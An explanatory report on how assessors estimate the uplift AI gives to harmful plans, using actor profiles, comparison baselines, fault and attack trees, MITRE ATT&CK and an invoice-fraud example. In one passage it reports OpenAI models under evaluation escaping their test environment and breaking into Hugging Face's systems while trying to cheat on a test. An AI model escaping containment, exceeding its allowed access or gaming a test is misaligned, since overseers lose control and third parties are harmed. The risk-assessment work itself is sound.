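# Assessing how much AI assistance adds to the steps of a malicious plan

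## What these assessments estimate and where the method comes from

Assessments of misuse uplift estimate how much an AI system would help someone carry out a harmful act, such as a fraud, a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. They compare what an actor could do with the system to what the same actor could do without it, including how quickly and reliably. A harmful act usually takes several kinds of work, and AI helps with some far more than others, so assessors divide the plan into steps and estimate the difference for each one.

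A model's answer to a dangerous question may add nothing to what a person could learn with other tools. In 2023 Soice and colleagues reported an exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for making them. Policymakers and journalists took notice. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) objected that the exercise had not tested whether the chatbot did better than other tools, such as Google. They added that later studies that did make a comparison had less clear-cut results.

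Writing a better plan also does not necessarily mean being able to carry it out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two results. In one study, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. The studies differed in other ways too, and a non-significant result does not prove that the effect is zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. The exercise ends when the output appears, so it does not show whether a user could have acted on it.

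### The basic terms

In invoice fraud, for example, a fraudster sends a company a false invoice in the name of a real supplier and hopes that the accounts department pays it. The *pathway* is the series of steps from the fraudster's intention to the loss, including any alternative routes. Here the steps are choosing a target, learning about its suppliers, writing the request, getting it paid, and moving the money. A *step* is one part of the pathway that can succeed or fail and that an assessor can estimate separately.

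The *actor profile* sets out the skills, money, time, helpers and aims that the assessor assumes. CSIS compares these to rungs of a ladder that are already in place when the actor starts, with AI supplying some of the missing rungs. The same model can therefore help a novice a great deal and a professional gang hardly at all, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting results separately for different groups of users. The *comparison condition* is the set of tools the actor has without the AI system, such as a search engine and a folder of genuine invoices to copy.

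A *bottleneck* is a step that takes a large share of the actor's resources or stops most attempts. If most companies call the supplier before paying an unfamiliar account, getting the invoice paid is the bottleneck, and a system that writes flawless business letters gives the fraudster little help.

*Uplift* is how much more an actor can achieve with the AI system than without it. Organisations use the word differently, however. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. Readers of an uplift figure therefore have to find out what the assessor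 compared.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. If 2 percent of a fraudster's attempts succeed unaided and 3 percent succeed with AI, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is one percentage point. If the unaided actor cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable, but the ratio is infinite whether the aided actor succeeds nine times in ten or once in a thousand, so the two underlying rates are worth asking for as well.

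### More actors, better attempts, more attempts

AI can add to harm by letting more people attempt the act, by making each attempt likelier to succeed, or by letting each actor make more attempts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, keep these apart by writing the risk as a product:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

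Some invented numbers illustrate the invoice fraud. Without AI, 100 fraudsters make 10 attempts each per year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $20,000. That gives 20 successes and $400,000 in losses. If AI brings in another 50 fraudsters, doubles the attempts each one makes and raises the success rate to 3 percent, there are 3,000 attempts, 90 successes and $1.8 million in losses. Losses grow to 4.5 times their original level, though no single factor more than doubles. An experiment that measured only the success rate would have found that it rose to 1.5 times its original level.

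The average success rate can fall while total harm grows. Newcomers may be less skilled than people who were already making attempts, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the additional, AI-enabled attempts their own success rate. If the original 1,000 attempts still succeed 2 percent of the time and the 2,000 extra ones succeed 1 percent, the average drops to about 1.3 percent, but losses double to $800,000.

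Other assessors divide the effects differently. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, distinguish *capability uplift*, meaning better skills that let more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from *throughput uplift*, meaning greater scale and speed. Capability uplift covers both newcomers and improved attempts. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale, but that model is long out of date. According to CSIS, in July 2026 OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, doing much of the work of an intrusion on their own. The product formula fits this kind of autonomy less well. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats extra attempts as a fraction of the existing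 volume, but acknowledges that a single actor running attacks at machine speed could make orders of magnitude more. The number of attempts would then depend more on the AI's capability than on the number of criminals.

### Fault trees, event trees and attack trees

The method of breaking a disaster into steps comes from engineering. In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which produced plutonium for American weapons, proposed treating a reactor disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts would examine each event in the chain and then combine the results into a probability. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the attempt failed within months. The staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, and the statisticians and engineers knew too little about each other's fields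 to help each other much.

Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the *fault tree* in 1962, and Boeing applied it to the Minuteman missile and then to aircraft. To build one, the analyst starts from the event to prevent and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with an OR gate if any one would be enough or an AND gate if all must be present. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a manual for the company's engineers, gives the example of an aircraft that leaves the runway on landing because a failed antiskid unit coincides with a slippery surface and a severe crosswind.

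An *event tree* runs in the opposite direction. It begins with something going wrong, such as a loss of power, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails, until each sequence ends in recovery or in damage to the reactor core. Nuclear analysts combine the two, and the NRC describes using an event tree for the whole accident and a fault tree for each system in it. Analysts add up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage to get its total frequency.

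The first full-scale exercise of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with more assurance than the data allowed. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. A review committee praised the method but found that the study had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the 1975 study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk, and both played a part in the accident. The study's analysis of which accident sequences mattered held up better than its confidence in the overall probabilities. Anyone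 who estimates the odds of a catastrophic misuse of AI has even less data on past cases, and should likewise expect the overall probability to be less reliable than the analysis of which sequences matter.

Reactor parts fail by accident, whereas an attacker looks for the easiest way in. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, adapted the diagram to computer security by putting the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. In his example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination or cutting it open, among other options, with OR joining these alternatives. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to listen in AND get the owner to say it aloud. Once each basic action has a price, the cost of an AND node is the sum of the costs of its parts, and the cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest branch.

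The rule about the cheapest branch means that an AI system can make one step much easier and still leave the actor no better off. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the bribe rose to $80,000, the attack would cost only $60,000, because the thief would switch to threats. With the bribe still at $20,000, a new tool that halved the cost of threats to $30,000 would not make the robbery any cheaper. Schneier also insisted that the tree is of little use without knowledge of the attacker, since organised criminals will consider things that bored graduate students will not. Attack graphs, a relative of the attack tree, let different routes share the same intermediate points.

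### Plausibility, performance and observed use

These diagrams don't specify what kind of evidence an assessor needs about the AI system itself. Goldstein, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and Sastry, of OpenAI, sorted that evidence into three stages. CSET also published a short version of their work for policymakers.

*Plausibility* is whether the system can do the harmful thing even once. For the invoice fraud, a tester would try to get the system to write a convincing false invoice. Success would not show that a fraudster gains anything over copying a real invoice. Failure is hard to interpret because a better prompt, extra tools or a second try might have revealed the ability. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

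*Performance*, which includes uplift, concerns how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does a task, including by comparison with other tools. One of their examples is a field experiment by Kreps and Kriner, who sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. So AI could pass for a constituent, at least in a letter, but the experiment could not show who would want to use it that way or how legislators' offices would respond once they noticed.

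*Observed use* concerns whether people actually do this with the system. The evidence comes from AI companies' monitoring of their users, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. It can correct wrong guesses about motive. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s American analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. However, covert misuse often goes undetected, the undetected cases may differ from the detected ones, and past use is a poor guide to how people will use newer models.

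The framework covers likelihood but not severity. Its quality is limited by the list of misuses people have thought to examine. It deals mainly with people using AI and only marginally with automated misuse.

### Who makes the assessments, and in what order

AI developers, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent researchers all conduct these assessments. Goldstein and Sastry point out that developers may have the best techniques for drawing out what a model can do, but also have commercial reasons not to search too thoroughly.

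The results take different forms. Rodriguez and colleagues aim to rank the stages of a cyberattack by how much AI would reduce their cost, so that defenders know where to spend. Other assessments give a yes-or-no finding on a threshold, such as those that developers set for their own models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, shows how much such a finding can hide. Its chemical evaluation detected no scientific uplift, but the model's help in refining the operational side of existing plans came close to the threshold. Murray and colleagues aim to estimate expected harm, or the probability that annual damage will exceed a given sum. This kind of estimate is the most useful for making a decision but the hardest to defend, because it needs figures for the number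 of actors and attempts that no test of the model can supply.

Assessors first define the actor, the harmful goal and the comparison condition, then divide the pathway into steps and draw a graph of which steps depend on which. They then either score how much easier AI makes each step or estimate the probability that the actor completes it. Murray and colleagues estimate the risk without AI before estimating what AI changes. Where data are missing, assessors ask panels of specialists, and where they can find a safe substitute for the dangerous task, they run uplift trials, which compare people who have the AI with similar people who do not. They check the result against whatever independent evidence exists before anyone uses it to decide on a release or a safeguard. Assessors may have to return to earlier stages. For example, if fraudsters turn out to be using the system for something that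 nobody had listed as a step, assessors have to redraw the pathway.

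## Choosing the actor, the harmful goal and the comparison without AI

Before estimating how much AI adds to any step, an assessor has to decide who the actor is, what harm counts and how large it must be, which tools the actor would have without the AI system, and in what form the actor gets the system. Each choice can change the result as much as using a different model would.

### Who the actor is

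AI developers publish safety policies that set out which model capabilities would lead them to add safeguards, and most of these policies mention the kind of person the company is worried about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares twelve policies on this point. For biological and similar weapons, OpenAI is concerned with "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, while the Emirati firm G42 describes someone with only introductory biology. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no actor at all. The start-up Magic gives the fullest description. Its cyberattacker is a talented computer science undergraduate with three months to spare and $1 million to spend on computing, a profile that is specific enough to test but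 fits few undergraduates.

"Novice" is too vague to define the actor on its own. One trial could recruit biology students and another historians, and both would have tested novices. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* addresses this by setting both a minimum and a maximum level of expertise for participants. Experience with AI matters as well as experience with the subject. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run uplift trials or were running them. One interviewee expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of becoming familiar with it.

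For cyberattacks, many assessors start from a scale that RAND devised in 2024 to judge who might steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It has five levels of "operational capacity":

- OC1: amateur attempts
- OC2: opportunistic efforts by professionals
- OC3: crime syndicates and insiders
- OC4: standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions
- OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions

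Each level comes with assumptions about people, money, time and equipment. At OC2, for instance, a single person proficient in information security has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

Actors' skill, money and time often don't rise together, which is a problem for rating them on a single scale. A former accounts clerk who turns to invoice fraud is an amateur by RAND's standards but may know more than a crime syndicate about how a company approves payments. Zhang's taxonomy rates an actor separately on six attributes. It was written mainly for developers of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and covers cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but it can also describe the clerk reasonably well.

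| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The former clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Extends what the field thinks possible | First of five |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Third of five: some specific expertise |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 people or more | First of five |
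| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | First of four |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Second of five: up to $50,000 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Fourth of five: one to six months |

Zhang based the money tiers partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which fell within the two lowest tiers. The tiers are harder to apply than they look. In the two worked examples, Zhang puts a researcher who has used little beyond consumer AI products in the tier for people who run models themselves, and a criminal gang that rents its infrastructure in the tier for actors who own theirs. An assessor is better off writing out a description of the actor and using the tiers as a checklist of what to mention.

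The choice of actor also affects which measure of uplift is informative. Suppose a system raises a lone amateur's chance of success from 2 to 4 percent and a state programme's from 60 to 66 percent. The amateur's chance doubles, but the state programme gains three times as many percentage points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also argues that a modest improvement can matter more for states, because they combine it with specialists, proprietary data and advanced laboratories. Insiders differ from both because they can already get past many of the checks that stop outsiders.

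### What harm, and how much of it

California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that California's law counts property damage from a single incident, whereas estimates of cybercrime usually cover a year. The difference matters for small, frequent crimes. Fifty thousand invoice frauds at $20,000 each would cost $1 billion in total, but none would come close to the legal threshold on its own.

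The choice of what to count in the total matters just as much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024. The larger figure covers the whole world, includes unreported crimes and counts money organisations spend on defence. If AI increased cybercrime by a tenth, the extra harm would be $50 billion using the larger figure and less than $2 billion using the FBI's.

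The assessor also has to say where the pathway ends. An invoice fraud might count as complete when the company pays, or only when the fraudster has moved the money where the bank can't recover it. The later endpoint adds a step at which many attempts could fail and AI might help very little.

### From 560 possible scenarios to nine

Nobody can model every actor attacking every target in every way. Murray and colleagues proposed combining RAND's five levels with official lists of critical infrastructure sectors and the types of attack in Rodriguez and colleagues' study of AI and cyberattacks. This gave them 560 combinations. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) reduced the number to nine in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

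They first sorted the sectors into a few broad kinds of target, such as data-rich businesses and critical infrastructure. They also rewrote the list of attacks with the help of cybersecurity experts, because an item like phishing is only one step of an attack. They then favoured scenarios that had been common in the past and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept a scenario only if they expected AI to make more than a negligible difference to it, and they dropped near-duplicates.

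The first of the nine scenarios is phishing by amateurs, which includes impersonating business contacts by email and so resembles the invoice fraud. The two OC2 scenarios are stealing data and breaking in to sell the access to other criminals. OC3 covers denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target's systems with traffic, and ransomware against a small company and against a large one. OC4 covers sabotage of a small and of a large infrastructure facility, and OC5 covers espionage. The small and large versions are meant to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on bigger and better-defended targets.

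Because the third rule removes scenarios in which AI was expected to make no difference, the share of the nine scenarios that show uplift is a poor guide to the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse. The first rule favours past kinds of attack, although experts had suggested to the researchers that AI might produce entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with an AI-driven worm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias but considered it acceptable because they were looking only twelve months ahead, when new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the total.

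That was a reasonable bet in December 2025, but the break-in at Hugging Face came seven months later. The attackers were AI models trying to cheat on a test, and RAND's scale has no level for them. Although one incident doesn't make new kinds of attack common, it suggests reserving a scenario or two for actors with no history, even if the numbers have to be guesses.

Trials are also narrow, because researchers usually have the resources to study only one or two routes to the harm. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied.

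### What the actor would have without the system

Company policies often don't specify what AI assistance should be compared with. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a comparison with a world "without generative AI", while OpenAI's describes what the model can do without naming a comparison.

Some invented figures for the invoice fraud show how much depends on this. Suppose that 3 percent of attempts succeed with a new model.

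| What the fraudster has instead | Success rate | Gain from the new model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI of any kind | 2.0% | 1.0 point | How much has AI added altogether? |
| "Internet only", including AI answers in search results | 2.3% | 0.7 points | What does the model add to ordinary browsing? |
| Last year's models | 2.6% | 0.4 points | How much worse has the past year made things? |
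| The best freely downloadable model | 2.7% | 0.3 points | What would withholding the new model prevent? |

All four gains are correct, and the largest is more than three times the smallest. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs the last row most. A government considering whether companies need stricter payment checks should look at the first row, because it has to deal with current fraud, whichever model the fraudsters use.

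The baseline in the first row has become very hard to measure because people who use a search engine now get AI-written answers whether they want them or not. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages (2026)* found that about 18 percent of the Google searches it studied produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results. Users clicked on a search result in only 8 percent of visits to those pages, compared with 15 percent for pages without a summary. The data can't show that the summaries caused the difference, but an "internet only" group in a trial has some AI help unless the researchers block it.

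Researchers also have to stop participants in the no-AI group from using AI. A patient in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug, as one of the specialists interviewed by Paskov and colleagues observed, but a participant in an uplift trial can open a chatbot on a phone. Researchers have suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking sites, and offering an amnesty afterwards to anyone who admits to using AI. These measures can produce a real no-AI group, but that group may not resemble any actual criminal in 2026.

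Strong open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that the comparison should be with an actor who has no AI. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back or see how it is used. The best of these models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so a fraudster who loses access to a commercial chatbot can switch to something nearly as good. A developer's own release therefore appears to add less risk when it is compared with what is already available. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Zhang recounts that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On that test the release added little to what people could already download, although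 OpenAI still concluded that it could add new biological risk.

One way to estimate a no-AI baseline is to use past data. Murray and colleagues based their cyber baseline on incident data, much of it two or three years old, because they reasoned that few attackers were using AI effectively then. They define the baseline as a world in which any AI that attackers have can't solve even the easiest benchmark task in their models. They note that GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the tasks in the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench in May 2024, but this is better evidence that AI was weak than that it was useless. Companies' defences and criminals' habits have also changed since the data were collected, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of those changes to AI.

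### Many small increases

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a large cumulative increase. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises the fraudster's chance of success by 10 percent relative to the previous release. A rule that triggered safeguards at a 20 percent increase would never apply, yet the success rate would rise from 2 percent to almost 5.2 percent. One specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give a similar warning about open-weight releases and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

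The problem gets worse when there are several developers. If each compares its new model with its rivals' best models, each can truthfully report adding very little while the total assistance from AI keeps growing. The simplest remedy is to always report two figures, one measured against what the actor could use today and one against a fixed point in the past. The fixed point will become less realistic over time, but only the comparison with it can show the accumulated rise.

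### What kind of access

Most of the public uses AI through a company's website or app, with safeguards that refuse some requests. Testers often have more access, such as a version of the model without safeguards or a budget for hundreds of attempts, so their results can overstate what most users could do. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, that a company that tests only the safeguarded version makes its model look less dangerous than it will be once users find ways around the safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker has complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Their estimates therefore describe the risk when safeguards fail, and an assessor has to account for working safeguards separately.

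Models with open weights need a stricter test, because anyone with the skill can retrain them to remove their safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that the assessor should measure what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model after modifying it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the harm that AI adds by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access through a developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for open weights. The idea is useful, but the values are so far the authors' own assumptions.

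The other distinction is between AI as an adviser, which answers questions but leaves the work to the person, and AI as an executor, which does the work itself. For example, a fraudster might give an AI agent a browser and an email account and tell it to find companies, write to them and deal with the replies.

When the AI acts as an adviser, the actor's ability to ask good questions and act on the answers limits the result. If an agent can carry out a whole step, the actor's skill at that step hardly matters. Money becomes more important because the actor pays for the agent's computing. Things the agent still can't supply, such as a bank account in someone else's name, also become more important. Zhang cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that agents succeed more often at cyber tasks with larger computing budgets. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate what an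 unskilled actor with some money could do.

An assessor should usually treat the two roles as separate scenarios. CSIS recommends recording which human interventions and physical constraints remain, which is a practical way to tell how far a system has moved from one role to the other.

### A scope statement for the invoice fraud

Put together, the choices for the invoice fraud might read like this:

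> The actor is a former accounts clerk who works alone, has $2,000 and ten weeks of free evenings, uses a chatbot about once a week and has never run an AI model on his own computer. He has no criminal contacts. His goal is to get a company with 50 to 250 employees to pay a false invoice for about $20,000, and to move the money before the bank can recover it. The harm is the victim's unrecovered loss in dollars. Without the new model, he has a search engine with its usual AI answers, a folder of genuine invoices, and any open-weight model he can use through a public website on December 1, 2026. A second estimate uses fraud records from before 2023 to approximate a world without AI. With the new model, he has an ordinary paid subscription with the safeguards on, and he may try workarounds other people have published. A separate scenario gives him an agent with a browser, an email account and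 $200 of computing.

The statement does not cover gangs, so an assessor who is worried about them needs to write another one. The usual mistake is to use data about gangs in the clerk's estimate anyway. Suppose that, with the new model, the clerk produces a believable invoice in 75 percent of his attempts, and that companies pay 4 percent of the believable invoices he sends. His overall chance of getting paid is 3 percent. But an assessor with no data on clerks may turn to police records, which mostly concern experienced gangs that get 12 percent of their believable invoices paid. Using that figure raises the estimate to 9 percent, which describes someone who writes like an amateur with a chatbot and follows up like a professional. If the clerk could plausibly hire such a professional, the statement should include the helper, what he costs and how the clerk would find him.

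The second common fault is to assume access that the actor would not have. A tester may get alarming results from a specially retrained model with no safeguards, and a report may then present them as results that a clerk with a $20 subscription could get. Testers can also assume too little access. The clerk could not remove the safeguards from an open-weight model himself, but as Tse and colleagues point out, a more skilled group can do it once and publish the modified model for anyone to download.

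## Dividing the pathway into steps

The scope statement defines where the pathway begins and ends. Murray and colleagues divide the pathway between those points using a process much like building a fault tree. They start with the harm, ask what must be true for it to happen, and then ask the same about each answer. They generally stop dividing once an expert could estimate every part.

In the invoice fraud, the harm is money that the company never gets back. That can only happen if the money has moved on before the bank recalls it, so somebody at the company must have approved the payment. Approval depends on a believable request, and a believable request depends on knowing something about the company and its suppliers. In chronological order, the steps are:

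1. Research a target.
2. Make a credible approach, in writing or by voice.
3. Get a payment approved.
4. Move the money before the bank recalls it.

Choosing a company and learning about its suppliers could be separate steps, but a fraudster does them together and an expert could estimate them together.

The assessor also has to say what counts as one attempt. In one cyber scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled, a criminal sends phishing emails to hundreds or thousands of people, and an attack on a particular target begins only when someone clicks. The criminal does the research once for the whole campaign but carries out the later steps separately for each target. If the former clerk studies the building trade for a week and then writes to fifty builders, it is simplest to count fifty attempts that share one piece of research.

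### Ready-made lists of steps

Computer security has standard lists of the things attackers do. One of the best known is the Cyber Kill Chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, developed at the defence company Lockheed Martin. They adapted the idea from American military doctrine on finding and striking targets. Their chain has seven stages:

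- *Reconnaissance*: choosing and researching targets
- *Weaponization*: packing malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document
- *Delivery*: getting it to the target
- *Exploitation*: triggering the code, usually through a software flaw but sometimes by fooling a user
- *Installation*: planting software that keeps the intruder inside
- *Command and control*: opening a channel through which the intruder gives instructions
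- *Actions on objectives*: stealing data, for example, or damaging it

The intruder has to get through every stage, so an effective defence at any one of them stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a brand-new exploit is wasted if the intruder delivers it by a route the defenders already block. In that case, an AI system that finds more exploits won't help the intruder much, because delivery is the bottleneck.

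The other common list is ATT&CK, from the American research organisation MITRE. Its *tactics* are the attacker's goals, such as stealing passwords, and its *techniques* are the different ways of achieving them. The current tactics are reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence (keeping access), privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement (getting from one part of a network to another), collection, command and control, exfiltration (taking data out) and impact.

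That makes 15 tactics, although Murray and colleagues worked with 14 in December 2025. The number rose because MITRE split defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment in April 2026 (*Updates*, 2026). *MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier changes to the list. Collecting data was originally part of exfiltration, and MITRE added impact in 2019 to cover attacks that disrupt or destroy.

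An assessment should therefore name the version it uses, and it can't simply reuse old numbers with a new version. If an attacker had an 80 percent chance of evading defences, assigning 80 percent to each of the two new tactics would lower the combined chance to 64 percent, even though the attack hadn't changed.

Unlike the Kill Chain, ATT&CK has no fixed order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that this is because attackers' goals change during an operation, and that some tactics may never occur. An intruder who gets into an employee's laptop may look around (discovery), steal a password (credential access), move to a server, and then have to repeat both steps there. An intruder who starts with an administrator's password may not need to gain higher privileges. Criminals also change their habits. Murray and colleagues mention that the ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal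 and encrypt its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it.

Murray and colleagues handle repeated tactics by including each tactic once and asking experts for the chance that every use of it succeeds. This keeps the model small but makes the question harder, because the expert has to guess how many times the intruder will need to move through the network and allow for the second move being easier, since the same method may work again.

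They still preferred ATT&CK to the Kill Chain because its longer list can describe both an amateur's simple attack and a state's complicated one. They also considered drawing an attack tree for a typical company network, but rejected it because no single network is typical, data on particular network set-ups are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate far too many numbers.

Neither list suits the invoice fraud. The former clerk never installs anything on the company's computers, so at least two stages of the Kill Chain have no counterpart in the fraud. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) says that ATT&CK doesn't cover how fraudsters prepare accounts, manipulate transactions and extract value. MITRE published a separate list for fraud, F3, in April 2026. Two of its seven tactics are new. *Positioning* means preparing inside the target's systems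 or accounts, and *monetization* means turning the proceeds into usable funds.

F3 fits better, especially at the end of the pathway, where monetization corresponds to moving the money. As with ATT&CK, its tactics aren't phases and don't all appear in every incident. The clerk doesn't need positioning, for example. But *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) was designed for detecting fraud. It includes a technique only if the institution can see its effects, and the first version covers fraud as banks experience it. An assessor of AI uplift also cares about what the fraudster does at home, such as rehearsing a phone call with a chatbot, which no bank will see. The assessor is therefore safer working backward from the harm first and then using a ready-made list to look for missing steps.

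### Deciding what to leave out

Listing too many steps is at least as easy as missing one. Murray and colleagues leave out anything that is helpful to the attacker but not essential. For example, perfect spelling helps a false invoice, but a company may well pay one with a mistake in it, so spelling is not a step. The effect of spelling belongs in the estimate for making a credible approach. In their cyber models, they drop a tactic if failing at it would not clearly ruin the whole attack.

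They also avoid counting the same failure twice. An attacker can get caught while delivering an email, moving through a network or removing data. If the estimates for those steps already include the risk of detection, a separate step for avoiding detection counts it again. For this reason, Murray and colleagues sometimes omitted defense evasion or set its chance of success to 100 percent.

Another rule is to leave a step undivided if data exist only for the full step. A bank may know what share of fraudulent transfers it recovers without knowing why it failed to recover the rest. Dividing the step "move the money" into several parts would replace one measured figure with several guesses.

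Murray and colleagues also avoid steps whose outcome changes what the attacker has to do next. Suppose the assessor adds the step "find out whether the company checks invoices by phone". The fraudster's plan would depend on the answer, and so would every later estimate. It is simpler to let the estimate for getting the payment approved cover both companies that check and companies that don't.

Research is an awkward step to assess because it rarely fails outright. A fraudster who can't find a target never makes an attempt, so failure at this step means fewer attempts. In some of their models, Murray and colleagues give such preparatory steps a 100 percent chance of success and let the quality of the preparation affect later steps. Good research, for example, makes the approach more believable. A reader who looks only at the research step will see 100 percent both with and without AI, and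 may wrongly conclude that AI doesn't help with research.

ATT&CK also lets an assessor divide tactics into techniques. The version described in MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, so the assessor needs a reason for including each one. Murray and colleagues divide a tactic only when AI's abilities differ meaningfully between its techniques, and then include only the techniques essential to the scenario. They don't divide a tactic that nearly always succeeds, because the extra detail would barely change the result. They also don't divide a tactic when nobody knows how the actor would carry it out, as with a state intelligence agency breaking into a network.

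By these rules, the step of making a credible approach is worth dividing, because writing a convincing email and holding a convincing phone conversation are different skills, and an AI system may be much better at one than the other. Getting the payment approved can remain a single step, since an auditor who has seen many such frauds could estimate it directly.

### AND, OR and CHOICE

Once a step has parts, the assessor has to say how they combine. Murray and colleagues use three kinds of join:

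- **AND**: every part has to succeed.
- **OR**: any one part is enough, and the attacker can try all of them in the same attack.
- **CHOICE**: any one part is enough, but the attacker can try only one of them.

Attack trees traditionally have only AND and OR. CHOICE matters because many attackers don't get a second try. The same two methods, an email and a phone call, could combine in any of the three ways. If the company pays only when a call confirms the email, the join is AND. If the fraudster can phone the next day when an email goes unanswered, and has lost nothing by trying the email first, the join is OR. If a failed email would put the company on its guard, or the fraudster has time for only one approach per company, the join is CHOICE.

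Some limits on the chance of success hold whatever the numbers are. With AND, the chance can't be higher than that of the less likely part. With OR, it can't be lower than that of the likelier part. With CHOICE, it lies between the chances of the two methods, and reaches the higher one only if the attacker always picks the better method. Treating a CHOICE as an OR therefore tends to overstate the attacker's capability.

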